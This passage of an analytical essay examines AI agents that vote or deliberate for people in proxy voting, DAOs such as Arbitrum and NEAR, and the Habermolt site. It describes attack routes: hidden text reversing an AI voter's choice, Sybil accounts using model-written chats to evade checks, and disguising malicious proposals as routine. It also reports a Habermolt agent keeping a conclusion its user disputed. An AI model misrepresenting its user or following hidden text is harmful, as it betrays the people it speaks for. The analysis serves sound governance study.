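Hall's three systems: 3 × 0.267² ≈ 0.21

By this measure, the future Hall describes is about half as concentrated as the market he wants to escape. But the comparison overstates the improvement, because advisers don't control votes in proportion to their market share. Many clients set their own policies or overrule the advice. Hall cites research suggesting that ISS's recommendation may move results by 20 percentage points, which is substantial influence but not control. And if all three AI systems ran on the same underlying model, a trick that worked on one could work on all of them. Counting them as one system gives a concentration of 0.8² = 0.64.

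Shared weaknesses matter most in close votes. Suppose a proposal is about to lose 55% to 45%, and a single system casts 6% of the votes, all against. If hidden text reverses that system's choice, the proposal passes 51% to 49%. A misleading paragraph might also fool analysts at ISS, but text hidden from human readers could not.

So far, large managers are adopting different voting systems. Wells Fargo ended its relationship with ISS in January 2026 and adopted its own voting policy on a platform that uses Broadridge's technology. Such moves will probably make results harder to forecast, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026). ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that Glass Lewis plans to stop giving all its clients the same recommendation.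 If each big manager writes its own principles and tests its own tool, an attacker has more systems to study.

The concentration Hall describes is more likely among smaller investors, who cannot build a Proxy IQ and will ask whichever chatbot they already use. Fulay and colleagues warn that such models may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others', and that shareholders who delegate everything may stop paying attention. Those shareholders would also be the least likely to notice if someone tampered with their vote.

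## Agents that vote in DAOs: Event Horizon, NEAR and Buterin's proposal

A vote in a DAO can take effect by itself, whereas executives and lawyers still have to carry out a merger that shareholders approve, and a judge can stop them. A DAO proposal may include a short program as well as an explanation. If the proposal passes, the program runs on the blockchain, usually after a waiting period. The program can rewrite the DAO's software or send money out of its treasury, the funds that its members control together.

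One of the largest DAOs governs Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply. Each of its tokens, called ARB, carries one vote, and a holder can lend her votes to a delegate while keeping the tokens. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, a proposal usually goes through at least seven days of discussion on a forum, a non-binding poll, and then a binding vote. This takes about five weeks if nothing goes wrong. Few holders follow the process. Someone with $500 of ARB has almost no chance of changing the result, and in 2024 turnout was typically a few per cent.

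### Seven million borrowed votes

Event Horizon, a company that runs voting pools for DAOs, wanted to give small holders a reason to vote. In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO agreed to lend it the votes of 7 million ARB from the treasury for a year. The tokens were worth about $3.5 million at the price Event Horizon later used, and the DAO still owned them. Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* set out how people would steer the pool:

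1. Event Horizon copies each Arbitrum proposal to its own site.
2. Anyone can get a free voter pass, which they cannot transfer, and vote there.
3. Voting on the site closes 24 hours before the Arbitrum vote does.
4. Event Horizon casts the entire 7 million votes for whichever option won on its site.
5. In the remaining hours, an oversight committee can veto the result.

Arbitrum's own votes count tokens, so Nora would gain nothing by splitting hers among fifty accounts. Inside the pool, each pass carried one vote regardless of what its holder owned, so anyone with a second pass could vote twice. The DAO's attempt to give small holders an equal voice had created a vote by headcount, which has a Sybil problem. Event Horizon planned to require Gitcoin Passport, which scores the evidence that a wallet belongs to a real person. It also argued that the pool was too small to pass a proposal without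 much wider support.

Turnout was poor, averaging 10 to 15 voters per proposal in the first six months, according to Event Horizon's midyear report, *The mission*. With 12 voters, each steered an average of more than half a million ARB. If they split 8 to 4, someone with five extra passes could swing all 7 million votes to the minority's side.

### From a dozen voters to 150 agents

After several dozen calls with users, Event Horizon concluded that people didn't have time to read forums and attend meetings for free. In 2025 it gave each user an AI agent. The user answered a few questions, which took under two minutes, and the agent then voted on every proposal until told otherwise. The agent read the forum discussion as well as the proposal and recorded a reason for each vote. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote and could overrule it by chat.

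By Event Horizon's count, the pool grew from about 10 voters to 150 in two weeks. These voters were agents, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were paying attention. A user who answered the questions in April and forgot about them would still be counted as a voter in June.

Around the time of the switch, somebody abused the pool. Event Horizon told the forum that it was reviewing "Sybil behavior" in a vote with about 30 participants. It suspected one of Arbitrum's own delegates, who was apparently trolling, and in a later post it blamed a Gitcoin requirement that it had set too low. Event Horizon didn't say in either post how many of the accounts were fake or who controlled them.

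Event Horizon responded by sending all votes through the agents, which it could freeze. It blocked VPNs, tracked IP addresses to find clusters of accounts, and read users' conversations with their agents to look for similar instructions. A user whose agent it froze could appeal on the forum, but had to reveal publicly that the agent was hers. The company accepted that this made the pool more centralised, but argued that access was a privilege because it was free.

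These checks could catch a lazy attacker, but they could also wrongly flag a family that shares one internet connection. A more careful attacker could evade them by having a language model write a different conversation for each account.

Event Horizon also expected the pool to become safer as it grew, because an attacker would need hundreds of agents to outvote a thousand genuine ones. That depends on how divided the genuine ones are. If h of them support a proposal and g oppose it, an attacker who opposes it needs k fake agents, where

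k > h − g

In a pool of 1,000 that splits 900 to 100, he needs 801. If it splits 510 to 490, he needs only 21, barely more than the 17 he would have needed in a pool of 30 that split 23 to 7. A larger pool gives little protection in close votes, where an attack is most tempting.

As its last safeguard, the company proposed that the pool abstain from any contentious vote it was likely to decide. This would have removed most of the danger to Arbitrum, but it would also have kept the small holders out of the votes where their 7 million could make a difference.

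### How the DAO took the votes back

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group that is also an Arbitrum delegate, asked the DAO to reconsider the 7 million ARB loaned to the pool. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave two reasons: the pool had not brought in the many small voters it was meant for, and the DAO's members had never approved a move to AI agents. Members could keep the loan as it was, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it.

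Event Horizon supported the proposal. Some delegates worried about the quorum, the minimum turnout a vote needs to be valid, because Arbitrum was struggling to reach it and the pool always voted. But a quorum is supposed to show that enough members cared about a proposal, and agents that vote on everything can meet it even when nobody has read the proposal.

Voters chose to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, and the *[RFC] Proposal* thread records that the committee holding the tokens began returning the other 6.9 million to the treasury. GFX Labs (2025), another delegate, had recommended the cut. It supported the experiment but thought 7 million votes was too many for something speculative.

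Agents kept joining the pool. In November 2025, 357 votes in the pool supported one proposal, 16 opposed it and one abstained, according to Goverland (2025), a site that tracks DAO votes. Each vote directed about 267 ARB, down from roughly 43,000 in the spring.

The DAO had lent the votes, so it needed only a majority to recall them and did not have to prove fraud or find the troll. A member who notices her own agent misbehaving can likewise recall the voting power of her own tokens.

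### Whether 1,000 agents beat ten people

Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 users "with 95% accuracy" are clearly better than ten people who cast their own votes and represent their own views perfectly. It saw "no inherent virtue in human action itself".

Suppose 1,000 users split 520 to 480 in favour of a proposal, and each agent has a 5% chance of voting the wrong way. If the errors are independent, about 26 supporters and 24 opponents end up on the wrong side, so the expected result is

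520 − 26 + 24 = 518 in favour, and 482 against

The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9 votes. The majority would have to fall 18 votes (2.6 standard deviations) short of its expected total to lose its lead. It would lose or tie about once in 200 such votes.

Ten people do much worse. If they are a random sample of the same users, the side with the most support among the 1,000 wins 43% of the time, ties 24% and loses 33%. Real volunteers tend to be the members with the strongest views or the most free time, so they are not even a random sample. On these assumptions, Event Horizon is right by a wide margin.

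The crucial assumption is independence. The same number of errors can do far more damage if they tend to fall on one side:

| Where the 50 errors fall | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 26 among supporters, 24 among opponents | 518 | 482 |
| 36 among supporters, 14 among opponents | 498 | 502 |
| All 50 among supporters | 470 | 530 |

Agents would produce roughly the result in the middle row if they misread 7% of supporters and 3% of opponents, which would still make them 95% accurate overall. Agents that share a model, a set of opening questions and a source of forum posts could easily lean this way without any conspiracy. Adding more agents would not remove the bias, just as a larger sample does not remove an error shared across a poll.

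The 95% figure is also an assumption. Event Horizon proposed to check its agents by following up with users after votes and treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Neither method measures an error rate, and continued use would include people who have forgotten about their agents.

An agent could even score well while voting against the wishes of every dissenting user. In one of Event Horizon's reports, 178 of 191 voters in the pool supported lowering Arbitrum's quorum. If those votes matched what the users wanted, an agent that always voted yes would have been right for 93% of them and wrong for all 13 opponents. A test in which users voted first, like the one Hall's delegate needed, should therefore report errors separately for supporters and opponents.

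The published reasons are a weak substitute for such a test. An earlier summary from the pool covered nine voters on a plan to diversify Arbitrum's treasury. Most of the reasons it listed favoured the plan, but the pool voted against it. Voters who gave no reason might explain the mismatch, but a member could not tell from the summary whether they did. The quorum report also included a debate between two characters, Alice and Bob, after which the supporters' "conviction" rose from 85 to 90 out of 100. That number is the output of a simulated argument, so it could rise without any user changing their mind.

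### NEAR's plan for AI delegates

NEAR, another blockchain network, planned to introduce agents in stages. In the first stage of Laing's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap*, written for the NEAR Foundation in 2025, agents would give advice, such as by explaining proposals and screening them for missing information. The next agents would be "archetypes", delegates that each represented a large group of members with similar views. A member could then adapt an archetype into a "digital twin" with a private memory of her own preferences. In the last stage, agents would make their own decisions and coordinate people.

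An archetype needs little information about any one member, but it reports a group's views, which that member only partly shares. If it makes a mistake, everyone who relies on it makes the same one. Twins could reduce that problem if they learned real differences between members, though a thousand twins built on one archetype could still inherit its errors. Laing also proposed letting members rate their agent after each vote, choose which subjects it may handle, and use a veto reserved for humans.

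The final plan was smaller. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled a dashboard for the end of 2025, a single AI delegate for early 2026, and, by mid-2026, a "manager agent" that would add and remove committee members. The delegate would vote according to the dashboard's assessment of each proposal, including how well the proposal fitted NEAR's mission and current priorities. Personal versions became a possible later upgrade. A member who handed her votes to the first version would therefore support criteria that the foundation's team had written, whether or not she agreed with them.

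*AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)* announced a working version of the advice stage, with a chatbot and proposal screening. House of Stake, NEAR's governing body, has said it is "actively developing verifiable AI delegates" in its *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* announcement. But NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* lists no AI delegate for any quarter of 2026, and House of Stake's plan for April to December doesn't list one either.

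Figures in that plan suggest one reason for caution. By 23 March 2026, 425 addresses had locked up tokens to vote, and only 139 of them had delegated to someone else. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence, and suspended its programme of officially endorsed delegates. The figures are weak evidence about holders who never locked tokens, and those are the people an AI delegate is supposed to bring in. Laing expects it will take years for AI delegates to hold most of the voting power, if they ever do.

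### Buterin's private voting models

*Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* reports that in February 2026 Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed giving each member a personal model instead of using a group delegate. The model would be trained on the member's messages and stated values. It would vote on thousands of routine decisions and ask the member about the critical ones. Prediction markets would reward good proposals and help to filter out spam.

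The ballots would be private. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, would show that a voter was eligible without revealing her identity. Secure hardware, or a calculation split among several computers, would protect any sensitive data the model used.

Secrecy makes bribery harder because a buyer cannot check whether he got the vote he paid for. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* describes a user who spent about $10,000 on borrowed voting power in an Arbitrum election for a committee seat that paid nearly $100,000 a year. A secret ballot would not necessarily stop a deal like that, since someone who rents voting power casts the votes himself. A buyer could also pay Nora to install a personal model he had trained, which would vote his way in secret.

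Privacy also makes an agent harder to supervise. Nora needs to know how her model voted to correct it, but if she can prove it to others, she can once again sell her vote. The system would have to show her a record that convinced only her. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a pitch for a rival system, proposes keeping the cryptography but having people cast the votes themselves. That avoids model errors but leaves the workload that keeps people from voting.

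The plan relies heavily on the model's judgement of what is critical. An attacker who wanted to avoid human review would try to make his proposal look routine. In May 2023 members of the DAO behind Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency, approved a proposal whose author presented it as a repeat of an earlier one. Voters missed an extra function in the code that he then used to give himself 1.2 million votes and take control of the DAO. A model might catch such a trick if it examined the code, but one that read only the explanation would probably classify the proposal as routine.

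### Who pays when a vote empties the treasury

Suppose Nora's agent votes her 120 tokens for a similar proposal, and the code sends $20 million to the proposal's author. He is the obvious person to sue or prosecute, if anyone can identify him. Who else could be held accountable depends on whose money it was.

If the lost money belonged to the DAO, the members have lost their own funds, and Nora is one of the victims. Another member who sued her would have to show that she owed him a duty of care and that her 120 votes changed the outcome. Small shareholders don't normally owe each other such a duty, and a court would have little reason to treat her more harshly because she used software.

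If the money belonged to customers, her position could be much worse. Under US law, people who carry on a business together for profit can form a general partnership without intending to, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. A DAO that has never set up a company or other legal entity is exposed to this rule. Three disputes show different views of what makes a token holder responsible:

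- **Holding the tokens.** In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers sued after a thief took about $55 million from a crypto lending service. A federal judge in California found it plausible that the token holders were partners, because the tokens gave them the right to govern the business and share in its treasury. They did not have to have voted.
- **Voting.** The same project later became Ooki DAO. In a 2022 settlement with its two founders, the CFTC reasoned that a holder who voted her tokens had chosen to take part in running the business and was personally liable for its violations. One commissioner dissented, partly because this would discourage people from voting. When the agency sued the DAO itself, nobody appeared to defend it, and the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 in 2023.
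- **Taking a larger part in the business.** In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another judge in California let claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken an active part in Lido's affairs. He dismissed a fourth because the complaint did not allege enough involvement.

None of these decisions followed a trial, and only the CFTC's reasoning in the settlement based liability on voting. That reasoning would be harsh on people with agents. Nora might own tokens for years without voting, then switch on an agent that votes that night while she is asleep. If the agent is her tool, its vote is hers, and she has joined the business by voting. She might be liable even if the agent voted against the harmful proposal, because the CFTC's test depended on taking part and a partner can be liable for decisions she opposed. On the view in *Sarcuni*, the agent would make no difference,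 because she became a partner when she bought the tokens.

Event Horizon's users fit none of this well, because they steered votes attached to tokens that belonged to the DAO and didn't need to own any ARB themselves. A customer arguing that they were partners could point only to their influence, which most of them exercised by answering a few questions.

It makes more sense to hold the operator of a popular AI delegate accountable than any of its users. The operator chooses the model and the instructions, sees how the delegate votes for everyone, and can stop it from voting on proposals that move money until a person has read the code. A fund manager with that much control would owe its clients a legal duty. The law is unsettled on whether a DAO delegate owes one, and holders can often delegate with a few clicks and no written contract. An operator who promised to review code and didn't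 would be easier to sue than one who promised nothing, so operators have a reason to promise little.

Much as with proxy votes, a company that sold a finished voting agent would be more exposed to liability than the maker of the general-purpose model behind it.

Some DAOs can protect their members by changing their legal form. Since July 2024, Wyoming has let a DAO with at least 100 members become a nonprofit association, whose members are not liable for its debts just for being members. That would remove most of Nora's risk. It would not help the customers if the treasury was already empty, so they would depend on someone stopping the payment in time. At NEAR, House of Stake gives a security council seven days to veto a proposal that has passed. If every voter has relied on an agent to read the proposal, the council members may be the first people to look at its code.

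## Habermolt: agents that deliberate for their users

An agent that votes in a DAO usually only has to choose between yes and no. On Habermolt, agents also write down what their users think and try to agree on a joint statement with other people's agents. Two software engineers, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, built the site during a research fellowship in 2026. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, they explain that groups such as tenants' committees constantly make decisions affecting people who are not in the room, and that an agent could speak for them.

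Low and colleagues report that by late May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent. *‘Supercooperation’*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on a workshop in Seoul, says that Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, became one of the most active users and that the petition site Change.org has since hired the team.

### From an interview to an opinion

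If Nora joined Habermolt, her agent would represent her in these steps:

1. **Interview.** The agent chats with Nora, asking one short question at a time about what she thinks and values.
2. **Memory.** It saves what seems important in a plain-text profile, which it uses in every later debate.
3. **Schedule.** At the intervals Nora sets, it joins open debates that the profile seems to cover.
4. **Opinion.** It writes two to four sentences on her behalf.
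5. **Statements.** It reads the other agents' opinions and may propose a statement that the whole group could support.
6. **Ranking.** It ranks all the proposed statements, and the site combines the agents' rankings to choose a winner.
7. **Email.** Once a week, the site asks Nora to review something the agent has done.

Nora can also send her agent to a particular debate. The agent first interviews her about that topic. She can edit her profile, opinions, statements and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the winner. A debate stays open until the person who created it closes it.

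The agent can influence the result before any debate begins, because its questions affect Nora's answers. Low and Duys give the example of a proposal to ban social media for children under 15. A parent whose agent asks about children's mental health will lean towards the ban, but the same parent may lean against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The instructions for writing opinions add another distortion. The agent is told to open with a clear claim, give the user's strongest reason and avoid presenting both sides. If the profile gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it has no clear position. These instructions discourage empty, balanced answers, but if Nora leans towards a rule and has serious doubts about it, they can lead the agent to leave out her doubts.

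### How the site picks a winner

Habermolt uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of options. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about short-term rentals. Statement A would license every rental, B would limit each one to 90 nights a year, and C would let each neighbourhood decide.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
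| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B 6 to 3, B beats C 7 to 2, and C beats A 5 to 4. Each statement loses to one of the others, so these contests alone do not produce a winner.

The Schulze method also considers chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes in its weakest victory. C beats A directly with 5 votes. But A beats B with 6 and B beats C with 7, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 6, and A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because its direct win has 6 votes and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 5, so A wins.

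Now suppose one of B's three supporters sends in two more agents with the same ranking. C's lead over A grows to 7 to 4, while A's lead over B shrinks to 6 to 5 and becomes the weakest link, so B wins. Low and Duys acknowledge that people could change a result by sending in several agents.

When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents next check the debate. Nora's ranking may therefore include a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

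### Statements that offend nobody

A winning statement should reflect what the group thinks and be specific enough for someone to act on. Low and colleagues tested Habermolt on both criteria by comparing its winning statements with statements produced in nine other ways, using the opinions from ten debates.

To measure how representative a statement was, they had an AI judge read each user's profile and opinion, then choose between that statement and a baseline. A single AI model had written the baseline from all the opinions. The judge also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. For example, "Rentals should respect their neighbours" would score 1, and a statement that the city must inspect every rental once a year would score about 4. They repeated the test with a second judge from a different company.

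| Method | Wins against the baseline (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) | Actionability out of 5 (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's Schulze winner | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, because a statement that names a deadline or an enforcer gives some people a reason to object. The conflict is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from one judge. The Anthropic model rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's and much more useful.

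No person took part in the scoring. The judges worked from the profile and opinion an agent had written, so they measured whether a statement suited the agent's description of Nora. If that description was wrong, a statement Nora disliked could still score well.

### How alike the opinions are

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, reasoning that agents drawing on real differences between people should not all write the same thing. They did not ask users whether their agents' opinions were accurate.

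Software can turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a and b are the lists for two opinions, their cosine similarity is

a·b / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. The averages were:

| How the opinion was produced | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| By Habermolt's agent, without consulting the user | 766 | 0.745 |
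| By an agent the user ran elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| By Habermolt's agent, after an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial profile, but they set the threshold at 200 characters, which is about two sentences.

The obvious explanation is that an agent with little information about its user gives the opinion its model would produce anyway. Habermolt's own agents all run on the same Google model. The outside agents presumably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike, so the cause may be a tendency that many models share.

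However, similar opinions don't necessarily mean that the agents were wrong about their users. The 54 users may really have agreed with one another, since a site for AI agents is likely to attract people with similar interests. An agent could also do very well on this measure by inventing a different eccentric opinion for each user, so a good score doesn't prove accuracy.

The lower figure for topic interviews is promising, but it comes from only 33 opinions. Users choose when to do these interviews, so they may pick subjects on which their views are unusual. The comparison also does not control for the question, and some questions produce more varied answers than others.

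As with Hall's delegate, a direct test would have users answer first and then compare each agent's text with its own user's opinion and a stranger's. If the text was no closer to the user's opinion, the agent would be presenting a typical view as its user's own.

### What a longer profile adds

On Habermolt, agents' opinions based on longer user profiles were slightly more like the others (a correlation of 0.15). This may be because users who write long profiles resemble one another, but larger studies have also found that personal detail helps less than expected.

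Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The model behind the twins scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and party, and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

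An accuracy of 75% can therefore be very weak evidence that a twin represents its particular person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from personality questionnaires, where models often had a low average error because they stayed close to typical scores. A better measure is whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too. In the study by Peng and colleagues, this correlation was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. The extra answers helped, but the correlation is still weak for an agent that speaks in someone's name.

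Studies of agents built from interviews have produced conflicting results. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which agents built from two-hour interviews matched people's answers to a large US social survey 72.8% of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. This is the best evidence for agents like Nora's, because nobody can expect an agent to match its user's answers more often than the user does.

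Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested a harder task. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the adults then answered 25 questions about moral dilemmas. A model that had read the full interview predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly. With no information about the person, it got 39.2% right, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored 40.7%. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, an AI auditor found nothing in the interview that pointed to the right choice.

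The two results are compatible if an interview reveals a person's general attitudes but not how she resolves a conflict between them. Nora may tell her agent that she values both quiet streets and property rights without saying which she would put first when the city proposes to restrict rentals. Asking her about rentals would help far more than collecting another ten pages about her life.

### Reaching the outcome the user would have reached

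A different standard is based on what the group decides rather than how an agent words its opinion. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as representing Nora well if the group reaches, on average, an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with Nora there.

Let Q be a number showing how good an outcome is for a participant. In simplified form, the agent's failure is

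D = | E[Q(outcome with Nora)] − E[Q(outcome with her agent)] |

where E means the average over many runs of the same discussion. The full definition takes the largest gap over all the decision procedures and measures of value being considered. A perfect representative has a D of zero.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that copying a person's every word is too strict a test, since a change of style may not affect the group. The test can also be too weak when the copy is imperfect, because a small early difference may grow as others respond to it.

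Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with records from groups of three to five people in the UK. In each group, the members had written opinions on a political question, an AI mediator had drafted a joint statement, the members had criticised it, and the mediator had revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms in people's place, then had the mediator redo its revision. Replacing one member's criticism or the whole group's in this way caused little or no drop in the members' predicted agreement with the result. Untrained models did noticeably worse.

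This result is encouraging, but the task was narrower than Habermolt's. The models wrote only the criticisms, and they worked from the person's own opinion on the same question. An agent that joins a debate unasked may have nothing from its user on the subject. Another AI model estimated whether people would agree with the outcome, and nobody asked the people themselves. Jarrett and colleagues also say they trained the models for simulation, not to replace human accountability.

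A single bad agent in a large group can still score well by this standard. Even in the experiment's small groups, an AI judge found little difference between the resulting statements when different models replaced one member, apparently because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. An untrained model still reduced that member's predicted agreement with the result. But in a debate with 54 agents, Nora's could state the opposite of her view and the same statement would probably still win, so by this standard it would have represented her almost perfectly. If all 54 agents erred in the same direction, the result could change, as it could in a DAO vote.

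An agent can also produce the same outcome its user would have while giving false reasons for her view. If Nora opposes rentals because of noise and her agent writes that she dislikes tourists, the group may reach the same decision, but she has good cause to complain. An agent that speaks in public therefore needs to meet both standards: the group should reach the decision it would have reached with Nora present, and she should recognise the opinion as her own.

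### When nobody opens the email

Habermolt relies on users to catch such mistakes. Before each weekly email, an AI judge compares the agent's unreviewed actions with the user's profile and scores the risk that each one misrepresents her. The email puts the riskiest action at the top, with a link to a page where she can edit the opinion, withdraw it or ask the agent to rewrite it.

The check can miss errors in the profile, because the judge relies on the same profile as the agent. If the agent misunderstood Nora in the interview and saved the mistake, an opinion based on it will look safe to the judge.

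Low and colleagues report that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. They also report that 82% of opinions were never revised, which means more than 400 were. Eight people are unlikely to have revised that many, so the total probably includes opinions that agents changed on their own.

In the few written complaints, some users thought the agent had made their view too strong, and changed "essential" to "supporting" or "always" to "generally". Others wanted the agent to mention a second consideration, and one could not understand the opinion. Of 12 exchanges in which a user asked for a rewrite, 9 ended with a saved revision. In one of the other 3, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of a world government, and the user gave up.

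A successful correction usually updates the profile, which affects future debates, but the site does not fix the same mistake in earlier ones. The more debates an agent has joined, the more old opinions its user has to find and correct herself.

A user who sets the schedule gives her agent permission to take part, but if she never opens the email, she has not endorsed what it said. Similarly, a person cannot legally ratify an act without knowing the material facts. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that even permission cannot come from passive use of a system or from accepting a platform's general terms. Choosing a schedule is more deliberate than either, but it doesn't specify which subjects the agent may discuss.

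A Habermolt opinion is supposed to be Nora's own, and the site's claim to represent people depends on that. Defenders of Habermolt could reply that voters don't approve every speech by their member of parliament either, but a member of parliament speaks under his own name, and voters can remove him.

What counts as endorsement might reasonably depend on what she did:

| What Nora did | What the site can fairly claim |
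|---|---|
| Never opened the email | Her agent predicted this view |
| Opened the email and changed nothing | She may have accepted the action it highlighted, but not the agent's other actions |
| Read the opinion and approved it | This is her view |

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party with seats in both houses of parliament, uses a chatbot to interview citizens about problems and draft a summary of each interview. The party receives the summary only if the citizen confirms it. This prevents most misrepresentation, but it excludes people who don't come back to confirm, who are often the busy people Habermolt is meant to help. A site could include them too by labelling unreviewed opinions as predictions and showing whether the winning statement would change without those opinions.

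Low and Duys suspect that users don't check because nothing depends on the result. If so, people might be more careful when a real decision is at stake. But low turnout in DAOs, where votes control real money, gives little reason to expect this.

### A voice for people without time

Habermolt is meant to extend citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents study an issue and recommend a policy. These assemblies can produce thoughtful advice, but they are slow and expensive and involve only a few dozen people at a time. Someone with two jobs and small children may be unable to give up several weekends even if she is invited. If she would otherwise go unheard, an imperfect agent that she can correct may be an improvement.

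The argument is strongest for people who could not otherwise take part, but Habermolt does not select for them. A former government minister, for example, already has many ways to be heard. Agents save their users time, but they do not make the group of users representative, because the users are volunteers, like the people who sign in on a bill in Washington State.

The main objection is that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part. Poll organisers want to learn what Nora already thinks, whereas in a deliberation she hears a neighbour explain that rental income pays for his mother's care, and she may change her mind or at least understand why he disagrees. If her agent reads his argument instead, the group may get a good statement, but Nora has learned nothing. Participants at the Seoul workshop similarly said that assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change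 their minds.

One experiment suggests that being represented can still change people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy, such as taxing AI companies or protecting jobs. Each person tried three processes:

- **Taking part.** The person joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people.
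- **Being represented.** An agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
- **Advising one AI.** A single model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone.

People who took part changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and people with a representative changed theirs by 13.9. The gap is small, but the study had no baseline for how much people's budgets would change if they just answered the same question twice, so an unknown part of both changes may not come from the discussion. The represented participants also rated the discussion as it happened, and several commented on how their agent had performed, whereas a Habermolt user whose agent joins a debate overnight may never see it. No one in the study talked with another human, so it did not test what Nora would gain from hearing her neighbour.

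Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for advising one AI. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, and their views on its accuracy explained almost none of the gap between the first two scores. One said it felt like having "no agency in the discussion". Nora might therefore be less satisfied with an agent that copied her opinions perfectly than with speaking for herself.

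Anthis and colleagues also found that giving each person one agent does not guarantee equal influence. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents pulled the group's budget closer to their users' wishes when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. A person who knew this could gain influence without creating a second agent. Habermolt limits this advantage because its agents rank statements instead of arguing back and forth, but an agent instructed to cooperate less could still propose and rank statements tactically.

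Some researchers would keep people in the discussion and use AI to make it easier to take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should lower the barriers to deliberation without replacing human choice with machine judgement. On the platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), people do the talking and AI flags abusive messages to human supervisors. Its designers think AI could also draft agendas for experts to check. This approach preserves the chance that people will change their minds, but it still excludes anyone who has no time to talk.

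Low and Duys accept that much of the value of deliberation comes from the process, and that predicting what someone wants is not the same as having a mandate to act for her. They present agents as a way to include people whom a group would otherwise leave out, not as a replacement for people who can attend. On that view, a city should not cancel a public meeting because residents have agents, and it should not report the agents' agreement as the result of a public deliberation.

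An agent could also bring part of the discussion back to its user. Before posting anything about rentals, Nora's agent could find the best argument against her position, perhaps the neighbour's account of his mother's care, and ask for her reply. She would spend five minutes on the debate instead of a weekend and would have a chance to change her mind. But the agent could then join only as many debates as Nora had time to reply to, so she would lose much of the reach that Habermolt was built to give her.

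## Tying agents to people: Moltbook and personhood credentials

An agent on Habermolt at least starts from something its user has told it. An agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral at the end of January 2026, needed hardly any connection to a person. Agents there post, comment and vote on each other's posts, and the votes add up to a reputation score called karma.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that within minutes of opening the site, its researchers found a key in the public code that gave them access to the whole database. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners. At most 16,999 owners can have had just one agent, so if every agent belonged to a listed owner, at least 98.9% of the agents were Sybils, meaning that they shared an owner with at least one other agent. There may have been fewer than 17,000 people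 behind these accounts, because the site identified owners by details such as an email address and an X account, and one person can have several of each.

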